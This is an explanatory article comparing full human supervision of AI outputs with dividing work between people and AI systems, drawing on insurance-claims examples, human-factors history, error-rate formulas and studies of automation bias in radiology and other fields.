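# Human oversight versus subtask ownership in human-AI teamwork

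## Two ways to divide work between a person and an AI system

In human-AI teamwork, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a piece of software or a settled insurance claim. Organisations arrange this work in two basic ways. Under full supervision, a human reviewer checks every AI output before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. Under subtask ownership, the person and the AI system each do different parts of the work, and neither routinely redoes the other's.

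Subtask ownership takes two forms. In case allocation, the AI system handles some cases and the person handles others. In step allocation, the AI system does some stages of each job and the person does the rest. Both forms involve a handoff, the point at which work passes from the AI system to the person or back.

### One insurer, three arrangements

Suppose a storm cuts the power and a customer claims A$250 for food that spoiled in her fridge. The insurer has to read her documents, check that the policy covers the loss, confirm that there was a storm, look for signs of fraud, set an amount and decide whether to pay.

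The German insurer Allianz launched a fully supervised system for such claims in Australia in July 2025. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents (AI systems that carry out a task over many steps by using software tools) prepare each claim in less than five minutes. Separate agents check coverage, look up the weather, look for fraud and work out the payout. The last agent writes a summary for a human claims handler, who must review the claim and make the payment decision before any money is paid.

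Allianz's pet insurance in Germany is an example of case allocation. Customers upload an invoice, software reads it, and AI models compare details such as the date and policy number with the insurer's records. If the result is uncertain, the claim goes to a person. The system processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

Step allocation is harder to find in pure form. Allianz's closest example is the Insurance Copilot, which it introduced in 2024 for car claims in Austria. The tool gathers the claim and contract data, compares the claim with the policy, flags discrepancies and drafts emails, while the handler decides on coverage and payout. But Allianz also expects the handler to verify what the tool has assembled, so the handler is still supervising it. Under pure step allocation, the handler would make the decision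 without checking the assembled file.

Full supervision and step allocation are easy to confuse because a person may make the final decision in both. Under full supervision, the handler receives an answer, such as "pay A$250", and has to find out whether it is wrong. Under step allocation, the handler receives a file with no answer and has to produce one.

Of 1,000 claims, handlers under full supervision open all 1,000, each with a recommendation attached. Under case allocation, at roughly the German pet-insurance ratio, handlers open about 500 and do all the work on them, and nobody looks at the other 500 before payment. Under step allocation, handlers again open all 1,000 but do only part of the work on each.

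Most real arrangements are mixtures. An insurer can let the AI system own the simple claims and still have a handler spot-check one automatic payment in twenty. Allianz has management dashboards that compare AI outputs with actual claim outcomes, which checks the system as a whole rather than individual claims. Small changes of procedure can move a system from one design to another. In November 2025, Allianz said that payout decisions on its Australian food claims are never automated. In March 2026, it said that potential rejections go to experienced handlers, but did not say whether a person still confirms every approval. If nobody does, the system now uses case allocation for approvals and full supervision for refusals.

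In *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025) recommend mixing the two approaches according to each task's risk and complexity. They would let AI systems do simple, low-risk work alone, add periodic validation as low-risk work gets more complex, and keep strict human oversight wherever errors are dangerous, even in routine work such as dispensing medication. They assembled this framework from other people's findings and did not test it against a simpler rule.

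### From Fitts's list to its critics

The idea of giving people and machines the work each does best is much older than current AI. In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on the future of air traffic control. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), named six abilities in which people seemed to surpass the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. It listed five for machines: responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deducing and computing, and doing many things at once. Taken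 literally, the list implies subtask ownership, with machines doing whatever they do better and people doing the rest.

Fitts and his co-authors warned that nobody could foresee what machines might be built to do, and they described some of their general statements about people as "little better than informed opinions". They also made an early case against full supervision, in which the future air traffic controller would watch over automatic equipment and take over when it failed. They thought this was one of the worst jobs to give somebody who has to stay alert, because people who watch for long stretches without acting get bored and inattentive. A controller who has not been following the traffic cannot make an intelligent decision in an emergency. They proposed instead that machines should monitor people and prevent breaches of basic safety rules, such as assigning two aircraft to the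 same block of space.

Thirty-two years later, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, turned the worry about monitoring into a general argument. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She argued that designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator with whatever remains, plus the duty to monitor the automatic system and step in when it goes wrong. But vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

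Bainbridge thought a more serious problem was that monitoring the computer is "an impossible task" for the operator. The plant's owners installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then they ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account than a person can, the operator can't confirm in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

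In insurance, the point about real time mostly does not apply, because a claim file does not change during review and a handler can take as long over it as the employer will pay for. The other point still applies, because it is unclear what the handler's disagreement is worth if the AI system is the better judge of a claim.

Bainbridge did not think Fitts's list was the solution. Dividing tasks according to what each does best, she wrote, takes no account of how the person and the computer fit together, or of how to maintain the operator's skill and motivation. Taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. She also passed on a warning from earlier experimenters that the person must know which tasks the computer is handling. Otherwise the two have the same trouble as a human team whose responsibilities are not clearly divided.

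Sidney Dekker and David Woods, who study how people work with automation, went further in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* (2002). They criticized all lists in the style of Fitts's, known as MABA-MABA lists ("men are better at, machines are better at"). These lists rest on the assumption that a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of a person's job. Dekker and Woods argued that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines can get along together instead of who does what.

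In the claims department, the objection would be that giving the AI system all the easy claims also changes the rest of the handlers' work. They would see only odd claims and might lose their sense of what an ordinary claim looks like, which they had relied on to judge the odd ones.

De Winter and Dodou (2011) defended the list in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*. They argued that it tells an engineer whether to automate a given function, which theories about people and machines complementing each other do not. They also pointed out that the 1951 report had already warned about fading skills and about taking over in emergencies. But they defended the list as a theory that explains how designers have divided work, not as a guide to how they should, and they conceded that machines had overtaken people on some of its entries. They noted that by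 1962 Fitts himself had come to call the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

Dekker and Woods seem right that we cannot work out the effect of a division of labour by adding up separate strengths, but that doesn't mean we shouldn't divide it. Somebody still has to decide whether a person opens the A$250 claim, and full supervision changes the handler's work at least as much as subtask ownership does.

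### What supporters of each design hope to gain

People who favour full supervision give two main reasons. The first is that a person may catch errors nobody foresaw. Fitts and his co-authors valued human flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown, since a machine can try only the kinds of solution that its designer planned for. That is less true of current AI systems, but supporters still hope that a handler might notice, for example, that the same photograph of a fridge has arrived from three different addresses, a trick that nobody set the fraud agent to look for. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) makes the related argument that designers tend to treat variability in human performance as a liability, although few of their solutions would work without it.

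The other reason is that a person stays answerable. Maria Janssen, an executive at Allianz Services, says of the Australian system that "the ultimate responsibility always rests with a claims professional". Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, also require human oversight for certain uses.

Supporters of subtask ownership point out that human attention is limited. After a storm, thousands of small food claims arrive in the same week as claims for wrecked roofs, and handlers who spend time confirming correct A$250 payouts have less time for families without a house. In the MIT Sloan interview *When humans and AI work best together*, the management scholar Thomas Malone says that combinations work best when each party does what it does better than the other. His co-author Michelle Vaccaro gives people the subtasks that need emotional intelligence and an understanding of context,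 and AI systems those that are repetitive, high-volume or driven by data. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol have made a similar proposal for radiology. Malone adds that the gains come more from redesigning the whole process than from dividing up subtasks, which is close to what Dekker and Woods were asking for.

### Error rate, workload, accountability

These hopes concern different things, so a fair comparison needs more than one measure. The error rate is the share of finished jobs with a wrong result, such as a claim that the insurer wrongly paid, wrongly refused or paid in the wrong amount. Under full supervision, it depends on how often the AI system is wrong, on the detection rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer notices and corrects) and on false corrections (correct outputs that the reviewer makes wrong). Under subtask ownership, it depends on how well each party does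 its own part and on what goes wrong at the handoff.

Workload covers time and mental effort, and checking is not always the lighter task. Bainbridge cites a study, reported by A. R. Ephrath in 1980, in which performance was worse with a computer's help because the operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer.

Accountability means having to explain an outcome and bear its consequences. The insurer as a company is accountable under either design. US insurers that use AI remain responsible for complying with insurance law, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*. The design can change whether there is also a particular person inside the company who saw the claim and can explain the outcome.

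### Better than whom?

An error rate also needs a baseline. A team can be compared with the person working alone, or with either the person or the AI system alone, whichever does better. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) call it "human augmentation" when the team beats the first baseline and "human-AI synergy" when it beats the second.

A human-AI team can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI system alone. In one experiment, people sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 55% of the time alone and 69% of the time with an AI system's predictions, while the AI system alone was right 73% of the time. In an experiment with the same design, in which people classified pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI system alone 73% and the two together 90%. Researchers who compared the two experiments suspect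 that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI system.

The hotel reviews were the more typical case across 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations. Teams scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the person or the AI system did better alone. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the papers. They report a gain of 0.53 over people alone and a loss of 0.35 against the better of the two. Only 171 of their 1,955 effect sizes come from comparisons that included the AI system working alone, so most of this literature can show that AI helps people but not whether people improve on the AI's work.

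The right baseline depends on whether full automation is allowed. If law, ethics or safety rules it out, the sensible comparison is with the person alone. An insurer that is free to pay small claims automatically has to use the harder comparison, with the AI system alone. Even then, average accuracy can mislead, because a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if she prevents rare, very costly mistakes.

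These averages also come mostly from one of the two designs. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's input, which is full supervision or close to it. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. They averaged a gain of 0.22 over the better party, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a fair-sized loss or a large gain. In the 2026 data, dividing the labour is associated with better results on both baselines. But Vaccaro and colleagues call that analysis exploratory. It compares different experiments, and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

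## When checking every output lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A reviewer lowers the error rate when she corrects an AI system's wrong outputs and raises it when she changes correct outputs to wrong ones. Suppose an AI system recommends a decision on each of 1,000 food claims and gets 10% of them wrong. The handler who reviews them has a detection rate of 60%, so she corrects 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and lets 40 through. She also changes 2% of the 900 correct recommendations to something wrong, which adds 18 errors. The insurer ends up with 58 wrong decisions instead of 100.

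### The error rate after review

Write e for the AI system's error rate, d for the reviewer's detection rate and f for her false-correction rate, the share of correct outputs that she makes wrong. The error rate after review, E, is then

E = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that get past the reviewer and the second is the errors she introduces. In the example, 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.058, or 5.8%. Review lowers the error rate only if E is smaller than e, which simplifies to

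e·d > (1 − e)·f

In words, the reviewer has to remove more errors than she adds.

Now suppose the insurer buys a better AI system that is wrong on only 1% of claims, and the handler's detection rate falls to 40% because errors are so rare. She corrects 4 of the 10 wrong recommendations and misses 6. She also wrongly changes 2% of the 990 correct ones, or about 20. The error rate is 2.6% after her review, compared with 1% without it.

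The error rate rises mainly because of the handler's false corrections, not her lower detection rate. If she caught all ten errors, she would still introduce about 20 of her own, and the error rate would still double. When the AI system is right 99% of the time, almost every claim she opens is already correct, so her review has no mistake to catch and may introduce one.

The two effects cancel out when the AI system's error rate, e, equals f/(d + f), where d is the detection rate and f is the false-correction rate. With a false-correction rate of 2%, the break-even error rate is 3.2% if the detection rate is 60% and 4.8% if it is 40%. When the AI system's error rate is below break-even, review raises the error rate of the final output. As the AI system's error rate approaches zero, the error rate after review approaches f.

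Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) give a similar condition for yes-or-no decisions in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* If the reviewer steps in only when she disagrees with the AI system, the team makes fewer errors than the AI system alone exactly when more than half of her overrides are right. In the first example, 60 of the handler's 78 changes were right, compared with 4 of about 24 in the second. An insurer can therefore test whether review helps without working out e, d or f, by sampling the decisions that reviewers changed and counting how many changes were improvements.

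In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of them made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

### What a check costs and what a mistake costs

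Even a review that lowers the error rate may cost more than it saves. Let c be the cost of one check and L the loss from one wrong decision. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper about software that reads invoices and bank statements, compares the expected loss with and without review. Accepting an output unchecked costs e·L on average, and reviewing it costs c + E·L. Review therefore pays if (e − E)·L > c, or

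[e·d − (1 − e)·f]·L > c

If each check costs A$5, reviewing 1,000 claims at an AI error rate of 10% costs A$5,000 and prevents 42 errors, or about A$119 per error prevented. Checking therefore saves the insurer money if a wrong decision costs A$250, but not if it costs A$100.

The break-even AI error rate, including costs, is (f + c/L)/(d + f). With a A$5 check, a A$250 loss, and the handler from the first example, it is 6.5%. If a wrong decision costs A$5,000 instead, it falls to 3.4%. But it can never fall below 3.2%, however expensive mistakes are, because a larger loss also makes the handler's false corrections more expensive. (With a perfect reviewer, the rule shrinks to e > c/L, an old rule from factory inspection: check every item if the share of defects exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a defect.)

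This assumes that all errors cost the same, which is often untrue. In the example with a 1% error rate, the handler removes 4 errors and adds about 20, so review reduces total losses only if the errors she removes cost, on average, more than about five times as much as the ones she adds. That could easily happen if she catches large frauds and her own mistakes are small underpayments. An insurer that wants to justify review this way should estimate the two losses separately.

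An evaluation should also measure the false-correction rate, f. This rate is easy to overlook because a log of corrections shows only that reviewers are making changes, and a count of the errors they caught shows only the benefit of checking. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* lists the rate among the figures that an evaluation should report, but does not include the study with real reviewers needed to measure it.

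So far d has been a fixed number, but a reviewer can usually catch more errors by looking for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this. If a draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. The first minute of checking finds an error with probability of about e/κ, and each find saves the time needed to clean up a missed error minus the time needed to repair it when caught. Checking is therefore worth starting only if e is greater than κ divided by that saving. If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 minutes to repair and 600 minutes to clean up when missed, the threshold is 5/590, or 0.85%.

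Above the threshold, a sensible reviewer keeps checking until the chance that she has missed an error falls to 0.85%. If the AI system's error rate drops from 20% to 2%, she saves about 11.5 minutes per draft, but the same share of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better AI system makes the work faster but no more accurate, until it is good enough that nobody needs to check it. Lijo assumes that every repair is sound. Including false corrections would raise the threshold.

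The reviewer also has to know roughly how often the AI system is wrong. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall because of the extra missed errors. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only 7 minutes. Lijo tested the overconfident case on an AI reviewer, not a person. When told that the drafts were ten times more reliable than they were, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate.

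An organisation also has to check outputs to measure its error rate. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than 0.85%, it has to audit 352 drafts in a row without finding an error. An insurer would need to do this kind of audit before it stopped reviewing claims.

### When the person and the machine make the same mistakes

To correct a wrong output, the reviewer needs something that points to a different answer. If the AI system misreads a blurred receipt, a handler who looks at the same receipt may misread it in the same way.

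Suppose the handler and the AI system each get 10% of claims wrong when they work alone. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 1% of claims, so the handler would have been right on 90% of the claims that the AI system got wrong. If both are wrong on 6% of claims, that figure drops to 40%, although her overall accuracy is the same. These percentages are the highest detection rates she can hope for, unless something in the AI system's answer prompts her to think again.

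Campagner and colleagues collected data from seven clinical studies that show this. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer, and then made a final decision. The AI system was simulated in five of the studies. The published counts are enough to calculate e, d and f for each study, as well as how often the clinician's first answer was also wrong when the AI system was wrong.

| Task | AI wrong (e) | Clinician also wrong at first, when AI was wrong | Detection rate (d) | False-correction rate (f) | Error rate after review (E) | Clinicians alone wrong |
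|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 22% | 86% | 11% | 12% | 21% |
| Ulcerative colitis | 20% | 27% | 63% | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 27% | 66% | 20% | 23% | 24% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 17% | 43% | 49% | 16% | 22% | 27% |
| Colorectal lesions | 27% | 48% | 42% | 5% | 20% | 23% |
| Small-bowel lesions | 19% | 54% | 39% | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Heart rhythm (ECG) | 30% | 67% | 29% | 17% | 34% | 41% |

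The more often the clinicians made the same mistakes as the AI system, the fewer of its mistakes they corrected. Some of this is expected, since in most of the studies a clinician who had made the same mistake seldom recovered from it. But the effect is large, with clinicians correcting 86% of the AI system's errors on spinal X-rays and 29% on ECGs.

Catching most of an AI system's errors did not guarantee a better result. Radiologists reading knee MRIs corrected two thirds of the system's errors but still did worse than the system alone, because they also rejected a fifth of its correct answers. Endoscopists looking at colorectal lesions caught only 42% of the errors but rarely rejected correct answers, and they lowered the error rate from 27% to 20%.

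Campagner and colleagues describe the four studies in which review failed to beat the AI system as a "dominance trap", and suggest that a strong AI system discourages people from stepping in. Their counts fit that explanation poorly. In all four studies, clinicians who kept a wrong first answer against correct advice far outnumbered those who gave up a right answer for wrong advice (238 to 21 on knee MRIs, for example). These clinicians stepped in too often, or at least on the wrong cases. Having them answer before they saw the advice may be partly responsible, since people who have committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. A claims handler under full supervision usually sees the AI system's answer first, so her d and f may both be lower.

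Shared information also makes people overconfident if they don't realise that they share it with the AI system. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. If one of them flags a patient, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If both do, and they rely on separate evidence, it is 83%. But if both flags come from the same shadow on the same X-ray, the probability is still 6.5% because the second flag adds no information. A doctor who treats the AI system's agreement as independent evidence will then be far too confident.

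Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model in which the person and the AI system each form an estimate by averaging a set of clues. They define the overlap as the share of the AI system's clues that the person already has. Seeing the AI system's estimate could never hurt a person who corrected perfectly for the overlap, but a person who ignores it counts the shared clues twice. If the overlap is below one half, even a weak AI system improves her estimates, because the new information outweighs the double counting. Above one half, a weak AI system makes her estimates worse.

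The model measures the quality of a set of clues by its precision, the inverse of the variance of its errors. Suppose a person's own clues tell her as much as she knew beforehand, and the overlap is 60%. AI advice harms her performance if its precision is below 0.4 times that of her own clues. Between 0.4 and about 1.2 times, she and the AI system do better together than either does alone. Above that, the AI system does better without her. If the overlap is above 75%, the combination is never the best option, whatever the AI system's ability.

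Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes the best option if AI systems keep improving and people don't get better at using them. This result assumes that people never learn to allow for the overlap, and nobody has yet fitted the model to data. Still, it suggests giving reviewers something that the AI system lacks. A handler who phones the customer about the fridge provides a more useful check than one who rereads the documents that the software has just processed.

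There is a hint of this among judges too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a sample of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Adding information to a statistical model improved its predictions of these better judges' decisions but worsened its predictions of the others' decisions. The better judges may have been picking out relevant facts that the algorithm did not use, although the sample is small.

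### What 106 experiments found

If this account is right, review should improve on the AI system's accuracy most often when the reviewer is better at the task than the system. A weak AI system leaves more errors to find, and a skilled reviewer should find more of them and make fewer false corrections. The seven clinical studies fit this pattern. Review improved on the AI system's accuracy in the three studies where clinicians alone were more accurate than the system, and failed to do so in the four where they were less accurate.

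The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues is a much larger test, with 370 effect sizes. On average, human-AI teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI system (g = −0.23). The second result depended on which was better alone: teams outperformed both when the person was better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI system when the AI system was better (g = −0.54).

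Simple averaging could not have produced the gain of 0.46, because a team that always landed somewhere between the person and the AI system would never beat the better of the two. People who were good at the task must have been using the AI system's answers selectively. Where the AI system was stronger, people who used it scored 0.74 above people working alone, but still below the AI system by itself.

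This is only an indirect test of the formula. The meta-analysis has no separate figures for detection and false corrections, and nobody randomly assigned experiments to have strong or weak AI systems. In the comparison against the better party, about 98% of the variation in results between experiments came from something other than sampling error. Some of that variation is related to the kind of task. Teams did 0.27 worse than the better party when people chose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or refusing a claim, and 0.19 better when people created something, such as a text or an image, though the second estimate is compatible with no effect. Showing people the AI system's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

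Vaccaro and colleagues explain the split with the hotel-review and bird experiments from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). People alone were worse than the AI system at spotting fake hotel reviews but better at classifying birds. Each participant judged 30 items with help from a simulated AI system that got 8 of them wrong. The average participant got 69% of the hotel reviews right with this help, which means about 9 wrong, one more than the AI system. On the birds, the average participant got 90% right, or 3 wrong, and so must have corrected at least 5 of the AI system's 8 errors.

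The experiment's details complicate the explanation that people who know birds also know when to overrule the AI system. Cabrera and colleagues showed some participants only the AI system's answers, while others also saw notes on the types of item where it was weak, such as a message that it was only 20% accurate on that type. The 69% and 90% figures appear to come from the participants who saw the notes. Those who saw only the answers did not do significantly better than people without AI in either task, and they did significantly worse on two similar species of woodpecker. So people who could tell the woodpeckers apart by themselves went along with the AI system's mistakes unless they were warned. Cabrera and colleagues also told all participants that the AI system was 90% accurate, which probably made them more likely to accept its mistakes.

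The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, which is a long time ago in this field. As *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its 2022–23 studies, which gave some reason to hope that the losses were fading. The 2026 synthesis on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues does not support that hope. It shares almost no studies with the meta-analysis and found a larger loss against the better party, 0.35. The loss was still 0.20 without the outliers, although it rests on just 54 experiments.

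Better AI systems have smaller values of e, so under the formula these losses should grow as the technology improves, unless people also get better at deciding when to overrule the AI system.

### Whether people had a chance to learn

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) think people could get better at working with AI, and that most experiments never gave them the chance. They went back to the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what participants could learn from. In the typical study, people did about 30 items in a single session with no practice and never found out which of their answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included a condition with outcome feedback, in which participants saw the correct answer after each item.

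It is hard to see how participants could learn when to trust an AI system if they never find out whether they were right to overrule it. Without that feedback, they have no way to improve either their detection rate or their false-correction rate.

Berger and colleagues then compared the results with and without feedback, again measuring the team against the better of the person and the AI system. Without feedback, teams lost 0.17. With feedback, they gained 0.12. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the estimated difference between them, 0.34, has a 95% credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model.)

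The contrast was sharper in studies where the AI system explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, teams lost 0.31, a loss clearly different from zero. With both, they gained 0.30, although that estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Berger and colleagues interpret these results to mean that an explanation helps mainly when people can find out whether explanations of that kind tend to go with correct answers. This would also account for explanations having no effect on average.

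The evidence is weaker than the argument because none of the 74 papers randomly assigned some participants to get feedback and others not, so the studies with feedback may have done better for other reasons. Berger and colleagues acknowledge this and call for experiments that vary feedback directly. In the three studies they found with data on individual items, people learned over time to side with the better-performing AI system only when there were informative signals to learn from.

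Even if feedback works in experiments, many workplaces would struggle to provide it. Claims handlers may never hear about a claim they wrongly approved, because the customer has no reason to complain, and they may learn of a wrong refusal only months later, if at all. The insurer could have experts independently decide a sample of claims and show handlers the results within days. This would cost money, but it would also give the insurer the figures for e, d and f that it needs to decide whether to keep reviewing.

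Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, compare talking a problem through with an AI system to receiving its finished answer. To study the first, they analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, alone and then in conversation with a chatbot. People alone were right 55.5% of the time. Working with GPT-4o, which scored 71% alone, raised their accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points. Working with Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 39% alone, less than the average person, still raised it by an estimated 16 points. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not answer by itself.

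Both of those models are far weaker than current ones, and a conversation about a physics problem is not a review of a finished decision. But Riedl and Weidmann ran the same analysis on older data from 1,621 people, in a set-up closer to full supervision. Some worked alone, while others received an AI system's answer with an explanation and could not reply to it. The gains came almost entirely from people accepting the AI system's answer when it was right. On every item the AI system got wrong, people who had seen its answer did worse than those who worked alone. Shared mistakes cannot explain this, since both groups faced the same items with the same information, so seeing the wrong answer must have made the error harder to catch.

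## Why reviewers miss errors

A claims handler can have all the documents, skill and time she needs to judge a claim and still approve a wrong recommendation. The risk depends on how long she has been working, how often she finds errors, what the AI system has already suggested, how finished its work looks and what she gains by checking. These causes usually act together, and few experiments separate their effects.

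### Long sessions and rare errors

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching came from displays on which very little happened. A reviewer who opens one file after another is busier, and as her attention fades she seems to speed up. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, the psychologist Dietlind Cymek (2024) asked people to search 320 blurred images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E, with Fs as decoys. Participants could sharpen only a small area at a time with the mouse, so Cymek could record where they looked and for how long.

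In the first of her two experiments, 60 people spent an average of 8.8 seconds on each image in the first quarter of the session and 6.9 seconds in the last. They also uncovered slightly less of each image as time went on. The number of Es they found did not fall significantly, so practice probably explains some of the extra speed. The session lasted about an hour, much less than a working day.

Participants who worked alone found only 40% of the Es. Several people found each one, so none was impossible to see. Cymek thinks participants missed so many partly because they were under mild time pressure and partly because Es were rare, appearing in only one image in ten. Earlier research on visual search showed that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. This effect worries people who run breast screening, where only three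 to five women in 1,000 have cancer, and airport security, where real weapons are even rarer.

When a person reviews an AI system's work, the targets are the system's errors, which become rarer as the system improves. The drop in the handler's detection rate from 60% to 40% in the earlier example was an assumption about how much this rarity reduces detection. Cymek did not vary how rare the Es were, so her experiment can't be used to improve that estimate.

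### How a suggestion changes the search

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without looking for evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, takes the clearest estimate of this bias from a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

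Inexperienced radiologists scored 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experiment showed that wrong suggestions can mislead even experts, but its figures do not apply to today's clinics. The pretend system was wrong on 30% of the test images, far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. Correct suggestions also helped the radiologists, so only part of each drop is due to harm from wrong ones.

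Incorrect AI results can lead radiologists to make errors they would avoid when reading alone. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, once without AI and three times with made-up results attributed to AI. For four patients with lung cancer, the made-up result was normal. The radiologists missed an estimated 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false results, depending on how they received them. For eight patients without cancer, the made-up result was abnormal, and the rate of unnecessary CT recommendations rose from 51.4% without AI to between 80.5% and 86.0%. The analysis covers only five radiologists, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

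The absence of a warning also affects reviewers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers each examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI system failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. Readers who have learned that the system marks suspicious spots may treat an unmarked image as already cleared.

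AI suggestions can improve readers' average performance and still mislead some of them. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI tool that detects aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). Half the scans contained a false AI finding. With the tool, the radiologists found 97% of the aneurysms instead of 88%, and they cleared the same share of healthy patients. But the three trainees became much more suspicious of the places that the tool had wrongly marked. They rated 63% of these places certainly normal without the tool, but only 23% with it. The three most experienced radiologists did not change their ratings, which is more encouraging than Dratsch's result, though it comes from only three people.

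People defer to each other in much the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI system.

### Learning or automation bias in a hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines how radiologists at a large US academic health system read real patients' scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. The data cover 117,063 scans from 2012 to 2024, including 62,915 taken after the hospitals introduced an AI tool. When the tool detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and displays an orange alert with a picture of the suspicious area.

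In the first year of using the tool, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. When the tool reported no clot, they disagreed in 2–3% of cases throughout.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer two main explanations for the fall. The radiologists may have learned from their patients' later outcomes that the tool was usually right, and so rejected fewer real clots. Or they may have developed automation bias and stopped looking hard for reasons to reject a finding. In the error formula, learning would lower their false-correction rate, and automation bias would lower their detection rate.

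Telling these apart requires knowing how many of the reported clots were real. If 88% were real, a radiologist who rejects 30% of the reported clots must be dismissing some real ones, while one who rejects 12% could be right every time. If only 75% were real, a radiologist who rejects 12% must be accepting at least 13 false findings in every 100 reported. The researchers had the radiologists' diagnoses but no independent verdict on each scan. Follow-up scans help little, because only 3.8% of patients had one within 30 days and a clot can dissolve in the meantime.

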